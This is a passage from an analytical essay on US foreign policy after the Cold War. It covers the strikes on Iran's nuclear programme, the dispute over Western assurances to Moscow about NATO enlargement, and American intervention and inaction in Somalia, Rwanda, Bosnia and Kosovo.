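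President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was within the limits. He objected to the expiry dates and to the lack of limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The other parties wanted to keep the deal but had little to offer Iran once the United States restored sanctions, including some that threatened foreign banks. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

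Trump opened new talks in April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round, which Iran then cancelled. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the sites had been obliterated, but Pentagon intelligence estimated in an early assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

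On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, again while talks were under way. Two days later the head of the IAEA said that the agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and nearly halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) puts American deaths at 18 by mid-September and the cost of operations at $38 billion by 1 August. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but it collapsed within weeks.

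Iran's ability to retaliate did not protect it the way North Korea's artillery had protected North Korea in 1994. No patron protected it either. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, but the treaty did not require Russia to defend Iran, and Russia did not fight.

### What the bombing achieved

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and that November an Iranian official said the country was not enriching uranium. But in November 2026 inspectors still could not account for the uranium it had already enriched, and in the previous quarter the IAEA had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran had also told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors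 were due to visit it the next morning and still do not know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, told reporters that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reported that he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could create new problems for Iran. Iran was still a member in late November.

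The 2015 agreement let Iran keep an enrichment industry, but inspectors knew where its declared uranium was. Bombing later wrecked much of the industry and left the uranium's whereabouts unknown. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether Iran can still reach the uranium and enrich it further, which nobody outside Iran can currently check.

### Whether primacy kept the number down

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. There are nine today:

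| Year | States with nuclear weapons | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5 | China joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France |
| 1970 | 6 | Israel had built a weapon |
| 1989 | 9 | India, Pakistan and South Africa had the means to use one |
| 1995 | 8 | South Africa had dismantled its weapons |
| 2006 | 9 | North Korea tested |
| 2026 | 9 | No known change |

The dates for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa are estimates, because those countries built their weapons in secret. The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their soil but never controlled their use.

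The number of nuclear-armed states is the same as in 1989, which seems to support the view that American primacy held it down. But even before the Soviet Union fell, nuclear weapons were spreading more slowly than Kennedy had feared. In the 1970s Washington used its alliances to make South Korea and Taiwan stop their programmes, and its protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to start one. South Africa disarmed as the wars on its borders wound down and apartheid neared its end. Argentina and Brazil, which both had suspicious nuclear programmes, settled their rivalry largely by themselves.

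American power made a clearer difference in some cases after 1991. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War, and American money and pressure helped to disarm Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, although Russia wanted those three disarmed too, just as it had shared the American goal in New York in 1995. Beckley observes that no country has started a new nuclear programme since 1991, but there is one probable exception, Syria, where Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Nobody can say how many more countries would have started programmes without American primacy.

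The opposing view is that the United States enforced the rules according to its own interests, and that weak states learned from this to arm. The first claim is well supported, since Washington tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons, forgave India and Pakistan for theirs when it needed their help, and attacked Iran, which had no bomb. The second is more doubtful, because Iran saw Gaddafi fall in 2011 and still accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and American intelligence agencies judged through 2025 that it had not restarted work on a weapon.

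The lesson may have had more effect on whether governments will give up what they already have. No country has surrendered a whole nuclear programme since Libya did. Iran has twice been attacked during negotiations, while North Korea, which has the bomb, has not been attacked. Iranian leaders now have less reason than in 2015 to expect a deal to keep the country safe.

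## NATO's enlargement and the dispute over what Moscow was promised

NATO, the alliance in which the United States, Canada and their European partners promise to defend one another, had 16 members when the Cold War ended. It now has 32, and most of the newcomers were once Soviet allies or part of the Soviet Union. Russian leaders say this enlargement broke a promise Western governments made in 1990, when they needed Moscow's consent to German unification. NATO replied in 2014 that nobody had made such a pledge. The dispute is hard to settle partly because it mixes what Western officials said, what they signed, and what Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude.

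### What Western leaders said

At the start of 1990 East Germany was falling apart and West Germany was preparing to absorb it. The Soviet Union had a large army in East Germany and, as one of the four victors of the Second World War, still had legal rights over Germany as a whole. Gorbachev could therefore obstruct unification, and he did not want a united Germany in NATO.

Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, made the first offer. In a speech on 31 January he said that NATO should rule out expanding towards the Soviet border. He had more than East Germany in mind. On 6 February he told his British counterpart, Douglas Hurd, that Moscow needed some assurance that if Poland left the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, it would not join NATO the next day.

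James Baker, the American secretary of state, took the idea to Gorbachev on 9 February. In the Soviet version of their talk, the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Baker spoke of guarantees that "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction will spread in an eastern direction". In the American version, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), he promised "no extension of NATO's jurisdiction for forces of NATO one inch to the east". In both versions, the assurance depended on American troops staying in a Germany that belonged to NATO.

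Baker then asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with an assurance that the alliance would not move east. Gorbachev answered that any broadening of the NATO zone was unacceptable. In the Soviet record, Baker replied, "We agree with that." American censors blacked out this part of the American record, but Baker repeated Gorbachev's answer in a letter to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. The two men did not make a deal. Baker said the Germans had yet to accept his approach and that someone might find a better one, and Gorbachev asked him not to press for a "bottom line" that day.

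On 10 February Kohl told Gorbachev that NATO should not expand the sphere of its activity, and Gorbachev agreed in principle to unification. The same day Genscher told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that NATO would not expand to the east, and added that this applied "in general".

Savranskaya and Blanton's *NATO Expansion* (2017, Briefing Book 613), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers, describes a "cascade of assurances" over the following months. Many were much vaguer than Baker's earlier one. In May Baker told Gorbachev that the United States was not trying to separate Eastern Europe from the Soviet Union, and Bush said he had no intention of harming Soviet interests.

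The clearest later statements against enlargement date from 1991, after the German treaty. In March the Soviet defence minister asked the British prime minister, John Major, about East European interest in joining NATO, and Major said that nothing of the sort would happen. That summer NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told visiting Russian legislators that he and 13 of the 16 members opposed expansion. The statements accurately described policy at the time, but Moscow had already consented to German unification, so they cannot have been part of that bargain.

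### What the treaty on Germany says

The two German states and the four wartime victors signed the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) on 12 September. The treaty required Soviet troops to leave eastern Germany by the end of 1994. Until then, only German units outside NATO's command could be based there. Afterwards, German troops assigned to NATO could also be stationed there, but foreign forces and nuclear weapons could not. Article 6 left Germany free to belong to alliances.

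The treaty Moscow signed in September 1990 does not mention NATO membership for Poland, Hungary or any other country. It also differs from what Baker had proposed in February, if his words were an offer at all, because it let the alliance extend to the Polish border as soon as Germany unified.

On the last day of talks, the negotiators were still arguing about the word "deployed" in the clause on foreign troops in eastern Germany, and they attached a minute leaving its interpretation to the German government. Despite this attention to wording, Soviet diplomats obtained no sentence about the countries beyond eastern Germany.

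### How historians read the record

Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the talks were never only about East Germany. Borrowing a phrase from the former CIA director Robert Gates, they say that Gorbachev and others "were led to believe" NATO would not expand, but they do not say he had a binding promise. In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) goes further, arguing that informal assurances are a normal part of diplomacy, that American officials gave them throughout 1990, and that enlargement broke the spirit of the settlement. He also accuses Washington of a double game, in which it described a Europe that would include the Soviet Union while preserving its own freedom to dominate the continent.

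The historian Mark Kramer called the pledge a myth and wrote that expansion into Eastern Europe never came up in the negotiations. Hannes Adomeit, a German specialist on Russia, argued much the same in *“Breach of Promise” by the West*, a paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS). He wrote that "jurisdiction" referred only to NATO's command structure in East Germany, and that neither side had reason to discuss Poland because neither expected the Warsaw Pact to dissolve. He also quoted Gorbachev, who said in 2014 that nobody had raised NATO expansion in those years.

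Gorbachev is a poor witness for either side. In 2009 he told a German newspaper that Kohl and Baker had assured him NATO would not move a centimetre east, and in 2014 he also called enlargement a violation of the spirit of what he had heard in 1990. Kramer's claim is too strong as well. The BAKS paper itself records, in a footnote, that Genscher told Shevardnadze non-expansion applied in general. Adomeit fairly calls this exploratory talk, but a foreign minister did say it to the Soviet government.

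Mary Sarotte, whose book *Not One Inch* takes its title from Baker's phrase, takes a position between the two camps. She accepts that Western leaders briefly suggested a limit on NATO in February 1990, but finds that Gorbachev never got them to promise it, and she calls Vladimir Putin's version a "betrayal myth". *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024) is a forum on her book. In it, Philip Zelikow, who handled NATO policy in Bush's White House, explains that Genscher saw no point in extending one of the alliances because he hoped a new pan-European organisation would soon absorb both.

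Sarotte's account fits the documents best. Shifrinson's claim that the United States played a double game is harder to establish. In October 1990 the Defense Department wanted to leave the door "ajar" for East European members, but the State Department objected that the United States should not organise an anti-Soviet coalition, and Bush sided with the State Department. It seems more likely that the administration was undecided about the distant future than that it was hiding a plan.

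Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude that the Bush administration did not intend to bring Eastern Europe into NATO, but they had much less reason to think that the United States had permanently given up the option. A permanent bar would also have settled Poland's future without giving Poland a say, although Moscow had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 that each state may choose its own alliances.

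### The Partnership for Peace and what Yeltsin heard

By 1993 Gorbachev, Bush and Baker were out of office, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO because they feared that Russia would one day try to dominate them again. In Warsaw that August, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that countries could choose their own alliances. Within weeks he changed his position and wrote to Clinton that the spirit of the German treaty ruled out expansion.

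Clinton's officials disagreed about enlargement. A State Department paper of September 1993 set out a timetable for new members that ended with Ukraine, Belarus and Russia in 2005. The Defense Department rejected it and proposed the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation. The programme was open to every European country, including Russia, but included no promise of defence.

Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, explained the programme to Yeltsin on 22 October 1993. According to papers published by the National Security Archive (2018), he presented it as a partnership for all rather than membership for some, which Yeltsin called "genius". Christopher added only towards the end that the United States would look at membership as a "longer term eventuality". In his memoirs, he suggested that Yeltsin had misunderstood, perhaps because he was drunk. The American cable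 suggests a simpler explanation, that Christopher began with the part Yeltsin wanted to hear and a listener could easily have missed the rest.

In January 1994 Clinton told Central European leaders in Prague that the Partnership for Peace was a track to NATO membership. The Polish president, Lech Wałęsa, warned him that Russia signed agreements with one hand and held a grenade in the other. The Czech president, Václav Havel, replied that isolating Russia was neither possible nor desirable. Clinton then went to Moscow and told Yeltsin that the Partnership was "the real thing now".

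These two messages came into conflict in December 1994. Republicans who favoured expansion had just won control of Congress, and NATO announced a study of how to admit new members. At a summit in Budapest, Yeltsin publicly accused the Americans of risking a "cold peace". He, Clinton and others also signed the security assurances to Ukraine there. On 21 December William Perry, the defence secretary, learned that Clinton had decided on rapid expansion after 1996. Three days later Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that NATO would develop "gradually and openly", according to the National Security Archive.

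Russia had no means of deterring NATO from enlarging. In May 1995 Yeltsin told Clinton that he saw "nothing but humiliation" in enlargement. Clinton answered that he would not speed the process up, but would keep refusing if Yeltsin asked him to slow it down. He did agree to wait until after both countries' 1996 presidential elections. This concession slowed enlargement somewhat, but Clinton also had his own reason to wait, because he wanted Yeltsin to win.

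### The Founding Act and the Senate vote

Yeltsin next tried to get limits on NATO's enlargement in writing. Responsible Statecraft reports that Dennis Ross, an American diplomat who had worked for Baker in 1990, thought the Russians were applying "the lessons of 1991" because the earlier assurances had never become concrete. At Helsinki in March 1997, Yeltsin asked Clinton to exclude the former Soviet republics from NATO, "especially Ukraine", and said he could not sign an agreement without such language, according to an article reproduced by the National Security Archive. Clinton refused, but Yeltsin signed anyway, calling it "a forced step".

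NATO's *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) rests on an "enduring political commitment", which is weaker than a treaty obligation. It set up a council for regular consultation with Russia. NATO's members said they had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. They also said they would rely on reinforcement instead of permanently stationing more "substantial combat forces", but only in the "current and foreseeable security environment". After Russia seized Crimea, NATO rotated battalions through Poland and the Baltic states so that it could say it was still keeping to the act's wording. The Russian scholar Markaryan argues in *The Importance of the Russia-NATO Founding Act in Russian-American Bilateral Relations* that Russia formally approved enlargement through the act because it was too weak to refuse, and that the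 act only delayed the confrontation.

NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join in July 1997. Their admission needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 30 April 1998. Neither Democrats nor Republicans wanted to tell Central Europeans, or American voters with family there, that these countries had to stay out of the alliance.

### The later rounds and Bucharest

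| Year of joining | New members | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | First former Warsaw Pact members apart from East Germany |
| 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | The three Baltic states had been Soviet republics |
| 2009 | Albania, Croatia | Invited at Bucharest in 2008 |
| 2017 | Montenegro | Formerly part of Yugoslavia |
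| 2020 | North Macedonia | Changed its name to end a dispute with Greece |
| 2023 | Finland | Applied after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| 2024 | Sweden | Applied with Finland; Turkey and Hungary delayed approval |

At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, George W. Bush wanted to offer Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, the programme that prepares a country to join. Germany and France refused, mainly because they thought it would provoke Russia. The leaders compromised by declaring publicly that the two countries "will become members of NATO", without giving a date or a plan. The declaration gave Ukraine and Georgia no protection, but it showed Moscow that NATO intended to admit them.

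Two days after the summit ended, Putin told Bush at Sochi that Russia would rely on opponents of NATO inside Ukraine and would constantly be "creating problems" there, because it feared foreign bases and weapons near its territory. Bush replied that he admired Putin's frankness. The National Security Archive obtained the transcript through a lawsuit in 2025. Russia went to war with Georgia in August 2008.

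### Whether enlargement made Russia hostile

How far enlargement caused Russia's later conduct is a separate question from what anyone promised in 1990. Maass and Shifrinson debated this point in *Correspondence* (2017). Maass accepted much of Shifrinson's evidence about the assurances but objected that Shifrinson had mixed it with questions of cause and blame. Russia could have resented enlargement without any promise, and could have attacked its neighbours even if NATO had not enlarged.

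George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, made the best-known prediction in February 1997. He wrote in *The New York Times* that enlargement would inflame Russian nationalism, damage Russian democracy and bring back the atmosphere of the Cold War, and all three happened. Kennan's supporters can also show that the grievance predates Putin. In October 1993, before NATO had decided anything, the American embassy in Moscow warned that Russians of every kind would see expansion as "neo-containment", and by 1996 a large majority of Russia's lower house, from every party, had joined a group opposing it.

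The timing is weaker evidence that enlargement soured relations with Russia. Russia suspended cooperation with NATO in March 1999, less than two weeks after the first new members joined, but it did so because NATO had begun bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Relations had recovered by 2001, when Putin raised the possibility of Russia joining NATO and became a close partner of Bush against al-Qaeda. The Baltic states joined in 2004 without a similar break. Relations worsened between then and 2008, but by that time enlargement was one of several Russian grievances. Putin was also complaining about the invasion of Iraq and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, and popular uprisings had removed governments in Georgia and Ukraine that Moscow could work with.

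In the forum by Herbst and colleagues, John Herbst argued that the cause lay in Moscow. Russia backed separatists in Moldova and Georgia from the first months after the Soviet collapse, years before anyone seriously discussed admitting particular countries to NATO. Herbst is defending his own record, since he helped write the State Department's 1996 rebuttal of Russia's complaints, but his dates are right. Putin's views on Ukraine also suggest that the cause lay in Moscow. At his first meeting with Bush, in 2001, he described Ukraine as a centuries-old part of Russia that party bosses had "given away", and in 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

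Others blamed American economic policy toward Russia. In March 1994 Wayne Merry, the chief political analyst at the US embassy in Moscow, wrote in a dissent that pressing radical market reform ahead of democratic institutions would turn Russia against the United States. The National Security Archive published the dissent in 2024 as *The Long Telegram of the 1990s*. If Merry was right, Kennan could have correctly predicted Russia's hostility but wrongly attributed it to NATO enlargement.

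The wars in Ukraine don't fully fit either side's account of enlargement. Defenders of enlargement point out that when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian law ruled out joining any military bloc, and the crisis had begun over a trade agreement with the European Union. Critics answer that Moscow feared for its naval base in Crimea and expected the new government in Kyiv to seek the NATO membership promised at Bucharest in 2008. Russia's demand for a written ban on Ukrainian membership before the 2022 invasion supports the critics. But Ukraine had no prospect of joining soon, and Russia did not attack Finland when it joined the next year, though this more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia. Finland is an imperfect test because Russia's army was busy in Ukraine. Still, Moscow's restraint there suggests that it cared about Ukraine in particular and not just about having NATO on its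 border.

Defenders of enlargement point out that Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine but no member of NATO, although Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking minorities like those Putin claimed to be protecting in Ukraine. This is good evidence that membership protects a country from a hostile Russia, but it doesn't show that Russia would have been as hostile without enlargement. Zelikow, who agreed with Sarotte that the Partnership for Peace was the wiser course, described the first invitations as gestures of solidarity that weren't a response to any concrete threat at the time.

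Enlargement probably made Russia more suspicious of the United States and gave Russian nationalists an argument that liberals shared. But it does not explain why Putin set out to take Ukrainian territory, which his beliefs about Ukraine explain better. The Bucharest declaration is the hardest decision to defend, because it gave Russia a reason to act before Ukraine and Georgia could join and gave the two countries no means of deterring Russia. Even Herbst, who considers enlargement vindicated, thinks its planners neglected the countries left outside.

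### Promises made while power is shifting

In early 1990 Moscow's army in East Germany and its legal rights over Germany as a whole gave it bargaining power. It surrendered those rights when the Two Plus Four Treaty took effect in 1991, and its last troops left in 1994. In return, the treaty barred the stationing of foreign troops and nuclear weapons in eastern Germany, a restriction that still binds Germany. Moscow also received unwritten assurances, but these depended on Western leaders keeping the views they had held in 1990, even after Moscow had lost most of its means of enforcing them.

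The dispute could have arisen without anyone lying. Major and Wörner were probably sincere in 1991, but they were describing their own intentions, and their successors faced new governments in Warsaw and Prague asking to join. Gorbachev might have got more by asking for a written limit on enlargement in the spring of 1990, though that would have meant planning for the end of the Warsaw Pact, which he still hoped to save. When Yeltsin asked for a limit in 1997, Russia had little left to offer in return.

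Clinton did keep one unwritten assurance, that NATO would admit no new members before the Russian elections of 1996. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, repeatedly asked for this promise in writing but never got it. The assurance was easier to keep because it had a fixed end date, Clinton was still in office when that date arrived, and he strongly wanted Yeltsin to be re-elected.

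## Intervention in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, and inaction in Rwanda

While Clinton bargained with Yeltsin over NATO, he had to decide whether to use American force against massacres that posed no threat to the United States. His predecessor had faced the same choice in Somalia. The United States had the means to act in Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda and Kosovo, and no rival was likely to fight to stop it, yet it made very different choices.

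| Case | Estimated deaths | What the United States did | Security Council approval for force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 1992–94 | 220,000 in the 1992 famine | Sent troops to protect food aid, fought a warlord, and left | Yes |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 in about 100 days | Pressed for UN troops to withdraw | None sought by Washington |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | About 100,000 | Led a short NATO bombing campaign in the fourth year of the war | Yes |
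| Kosovo, 1998–99 | About 10,000 Albanians, most of them after the bombing began | Led 78 days of NATO bombing | No |

All four figures are rough. The Somali figure comes from The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*, and the Rwandan range comes from Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*.

### Somalia, from famine relief to a manhunt

The Somali dictator Mohammed Siad Barre fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991, and clan militias fought over what remained of the state. Drought followed, and gunmen stole the food that relief agencies sent. *Mortality rates in displaced and resident populations of central Somalia*, a survey from late 1992, estimated that 74 per cent of the children under five in camps at the town of Baidoa had died in less than eight months.

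By July 1992 the UN's envoy, Mohamed Sahnoun, estimated that 1.5 million Somalis faced imminent starvation. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole 2005), an official history, describes how George H. W. Bush began airlifting food that August while the military's Joint Staff resisted sending ground troops into what it called a "no-win situation". Press reports of mass starvation kept up the pressure to intervene. In late November Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reluctantly agreed that only a large ground force would work, and the first troops landed on 9 December. About 25,000 Americans eventually took part.

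Powell kept the troops' task narrow. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wanted them to disarm the whole country, but they only guarded food and made the militias store their heavy weapons. By May 1993, when the UN took over, starvation had almost stopped. The troops may deserve only a small part of the credit. According to the encyclopedia article *1992 famine in Somalia*, the Refugee Policy Group, a Washington organisation, estimated that foreign aid saved about 100,000 lives, only 10,000 of them after the troops arrived. The earlier American airlift, which put far fewer people at risk, may have saved 40,000.

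The UN wanted to rebuild a Somali government, a much larger aim than famine relief. In June 1993 the militia of Mohammed Farah Aideed killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible. Powell did not see the final text of that resolution before the White House approved it. The head of the UN mission, a retired American admiral, issued a warrant for Aideed and offered a reward, and in August Washington sent 440 special operations troops to catch him. On 3 October Somali fighters trapped some of them in Mogadishu after a raid. Eighteen Americans and several hundred Somalis died, and television showed a crowd dragging an American's body through the streets.

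Clinton announced within days of the battle that American forces would leave by the end of March 1994. He could not name an American interest in Somalia worth more deaths, although the forces were still able to fight. Poole blames the outcome on officials who kept debating tactics without deciding what they wanted to achieve. Powell had advised withdrawal three days before the battle, so the deaths hastened a retreat that some in Washington already favoured.

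### What Washington knew about Rwanda

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In August 1993 its Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, agreed to share power with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and the UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to oversee the agreement. History News Network's *Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* reports that the United States voted for the mission mainly because France promised in return to keep French troops in Somalia. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane. Within hours Hutu extremists in the army and militias set up roadblocks and began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu.

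Human Rights Watch reports that a CIA analyst predicted in January 1994 that renewed conflict in Rwanda might kill half a million people. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) includes a Pentagon note of 11 April forecasting "hundreds of thousands of deaths" if the peace process failed. A second collection, *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2004), shows that a CIA daily report used the word "genocide" on 23 April. Three days later, State Department analysts wrote that 500,000 people might already be dead.

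Human Rights Watch counted about 900 elite Belgian and French soldiers who flew into Rwanda to evacuate foreigners, and 300 US marines in Burundi, less than half an hour away by air. The UN force was much weaker than its size suggests, with food for less than two weeks, no ambulance, and often only one or two working armoured vehicles. Its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, asked for 5,000 well-equipped troops and permission to stop the killing.

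Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, lost troops instead of getting the reinforcements he wanted. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April, and Belgium decided to withdraw the rest of its contingent. On 15 April the State Department told its diplomats at the UN to oppose keeping any peacekeepers in Rwanda. By 21 April its officials had noticed that the force was sheltering 12,000 people in the capital, Kigali, and advised against abandoning them. That day the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270, though about 450 stayed.

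The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops. *Rwanda Peacekeeping Force Commander Roméo Dallaire* (Fisher, 2015) quotes Dallaire's cable of 20 June, which called the delay in sending them "nothing less than scandalous". An American diplomat recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that officials in Washington spent part of a meeting in late May discussing what colour to paint the armoured vehicles. The RPF ended the genocide in July by winning the war, before the reinforcements arrived. French troops who entered in late June saved tens of thousands of Tutsi but let many of the genocide's organisers escape.

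### The word "genocide" and the new rules on peacekeeping

American officials avoided publicly using the word "genocide" for the killings in Rwanda for two months. A Pentagon paper of 1 May warned that a finding of genocide might commit the government to "do something". Later that month Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, allowed his staff to say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred. When a reporter asked how many acts of genocide make a genocide, a State Department spokesperson could not answer, according to Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide*. Christopher used the word himself on 10 June. His officials had already advised him that the term created no legal duty to act, so the risk in using it was public pressure.

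On 3 May Clinton had signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), which set tests for American support of peace operations. According to the White House's *President Clinton Signs New Peacekeeping Policy* (1994), officials would ask before voting for a UN mission whether it served American interests, had clear objectives and enough troops and money, and would end at a foreseeable point. They would apply stricter tests, including support in Congress, before sending Americans, and the strictest tests where combat was likely.

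The battle of Mogadishu did not create PDD-25, although it is usually given as the cause of both the directive and the inaction in Rwanda. The Wilson Center's *PDD-25 and the Genocide in Rwanda* cites a draft from September 1993, weeks before the battle, that already contained the directive's strict tests. On 29 September 1993 Richard Clarke, a White House official, suggested that Rwanda might be the case that would prove America could say "no" to a new mission. The paper goes too far in concluding that there was no link at all, since it also accepts that the battle made Clinton less willing to enter another African war.

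PDD-25 did not forbid action in Rwanda. It counted an urgent humanitarian disaster combined with violence as a threat to peace, directed officials to weigh the consequences of doing nothing, and made no single test decisive.

### How many lives intervention could have saved

Dallaire believed that 5,000 troops could have prevented most of the killing. Feil, reporting on a panel of senior officers, agreed that such a force could have changed the outcome if it had arrived between 7 and 21 April. The political scientist Alan Kuperman rejected this in a magazine article and then in a book, Kuperman (2001), in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*. He estimated what three American operations could have achieved:

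| Operation | Force | Tutsi lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the war and the killing everywhere | About 15,000 troops | About 125,000 |
| Protect the south and west, away from the fighting between the armies | About 6,000 troops | About 100,000 |
| Patrol, threaten or bomb from neighbouring countries | Aircraft only | Perhaps 75,000 |

Kuperman estimated that even the largest operation would have saved only a quarter of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died. He assumed that 250,000 were already dead by 21 April, and that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April because early news reports described a civil war centred on Kigali. The large force and its equipment would have weighed about 26,500 tons, so the airlift alone would have taken 33 days at an optimistic 800 tons a day. Troops would have reached most of the countryside in the second half of May.

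Alison Des Forges, who wrote Human Rights Watch's history of the genocide, attacked these assumptions in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000). She argued that American officials knew within two days that extremists had seized power and were killing Tutsi both in and outside the capital. She also thought that much smaller measures would have worked, because the troops already in Kigali could have deterred the killers and jamming the extremists' radio would have cut off their orders to the population. Twice, angry telephone calls from foreign governments had stopped attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a Kigali hotel. According to the magazine Reason, she believed that stopping the organisers in the capital would have discouraged killers elsewhere because Rwanda was highly centralised.

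Kuperman replied that, according to her own book, hundreds of thousands of people were dead after two weeks, and that Hutu forces in Kigali outnumbered the European evacuation troops by five to one. He expected the killers to speed up if they heard that a rescue was coming.

The argument about what Clinton knew matters less than it seems. Kuperman estimates that about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, and that the largest operation he considers would have left 275,000 alive. If the order had been given on 11 April, the date of the Pentagon's forecast, the same slow airlift would have got troops to the countryside in early May and saved at most another 25,000. Des Forges's case therefore depends on whether a quick show of force in Kigali would have stopped the killing in the villages. Nobody can know, but trying would have taken little, and even Kuperman's lowest estimate of the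 lives an intervention could have saved is several times the number that the troops may have saved in Somalia.

Both agreed that trying to prevent the genocide held more promise than intervening after it began. Belgium had asked for a stronger UN force early in 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the request because of the cost and the danger to peacekeepers. Kuperman thought that 5,000 good troops in place before April might have averted the genocide.

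### Bosnia's three years of waiting

Bosnia left Yugoslavia in the spring of 1992. Bosnian Serb forces, armed and backed by Serbia, seized about 70 per cent of the country and killed or expelled Muslims and Croats living there. After journalists exposed the Serbs' detention camps that August, outside governments could not claim ignorance.

Bush left the war in Bosnia to the Europeans, who sent peacekeepers to escort aid. In May 1993 Clinton proposed arming the Bosnian government and bombing the Serbs. Britain and France refused because the Serbs could retaliate against their troops, and Clinton dropped the idea. African governments already saw the contrast with Rwanda in April 1994, when a Nigerian diplomat told the Americans that he could not understand how the West could consider reinforcing the UN in Bosnia while withdrawing it from Rwanda.

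In May 1995 the Serbs answered NATO air strikes by taking hundreds of peacekeepers hostage. In July they overran Srebrenica, a UN safe area guarded by a few hundred Dutch soldiers, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The UN mission looked close to collapse, and if it withdrew, Clinton would have to keep his promise to send American troops to help evacuate it. Congress was also voting to end the arms embargo over his objections, in a campaign led by Robert Dole, his likely opponent in 1996.

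The allies moved their exposed peacekeepers to safer positions. On 28 August a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo, and two days later NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about two weeks. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were meanwhile driving the Serbs back, which probably mattered as much as the bombing. In November the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia met at an air base in Dayton, Ohio, and agreed to keep Bosnia as one state with two largely self-governing parts. NATO sent 60,000 troops to enforce the agreement, a third of them American. The war has not resumed, though the two parts still obstruct each other.

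### Kosovo and the missing UN vote

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia. In 1998 Serbian forces fought Albanian guerrillas there and drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. With Bosnia in mind, American officials moved much faster than they had there. When Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević refused to let NATO troops into the province, the alliance began bombing on 24 March 1999. It did not seek Security Council authorization because Russia and China would have vetoed it.

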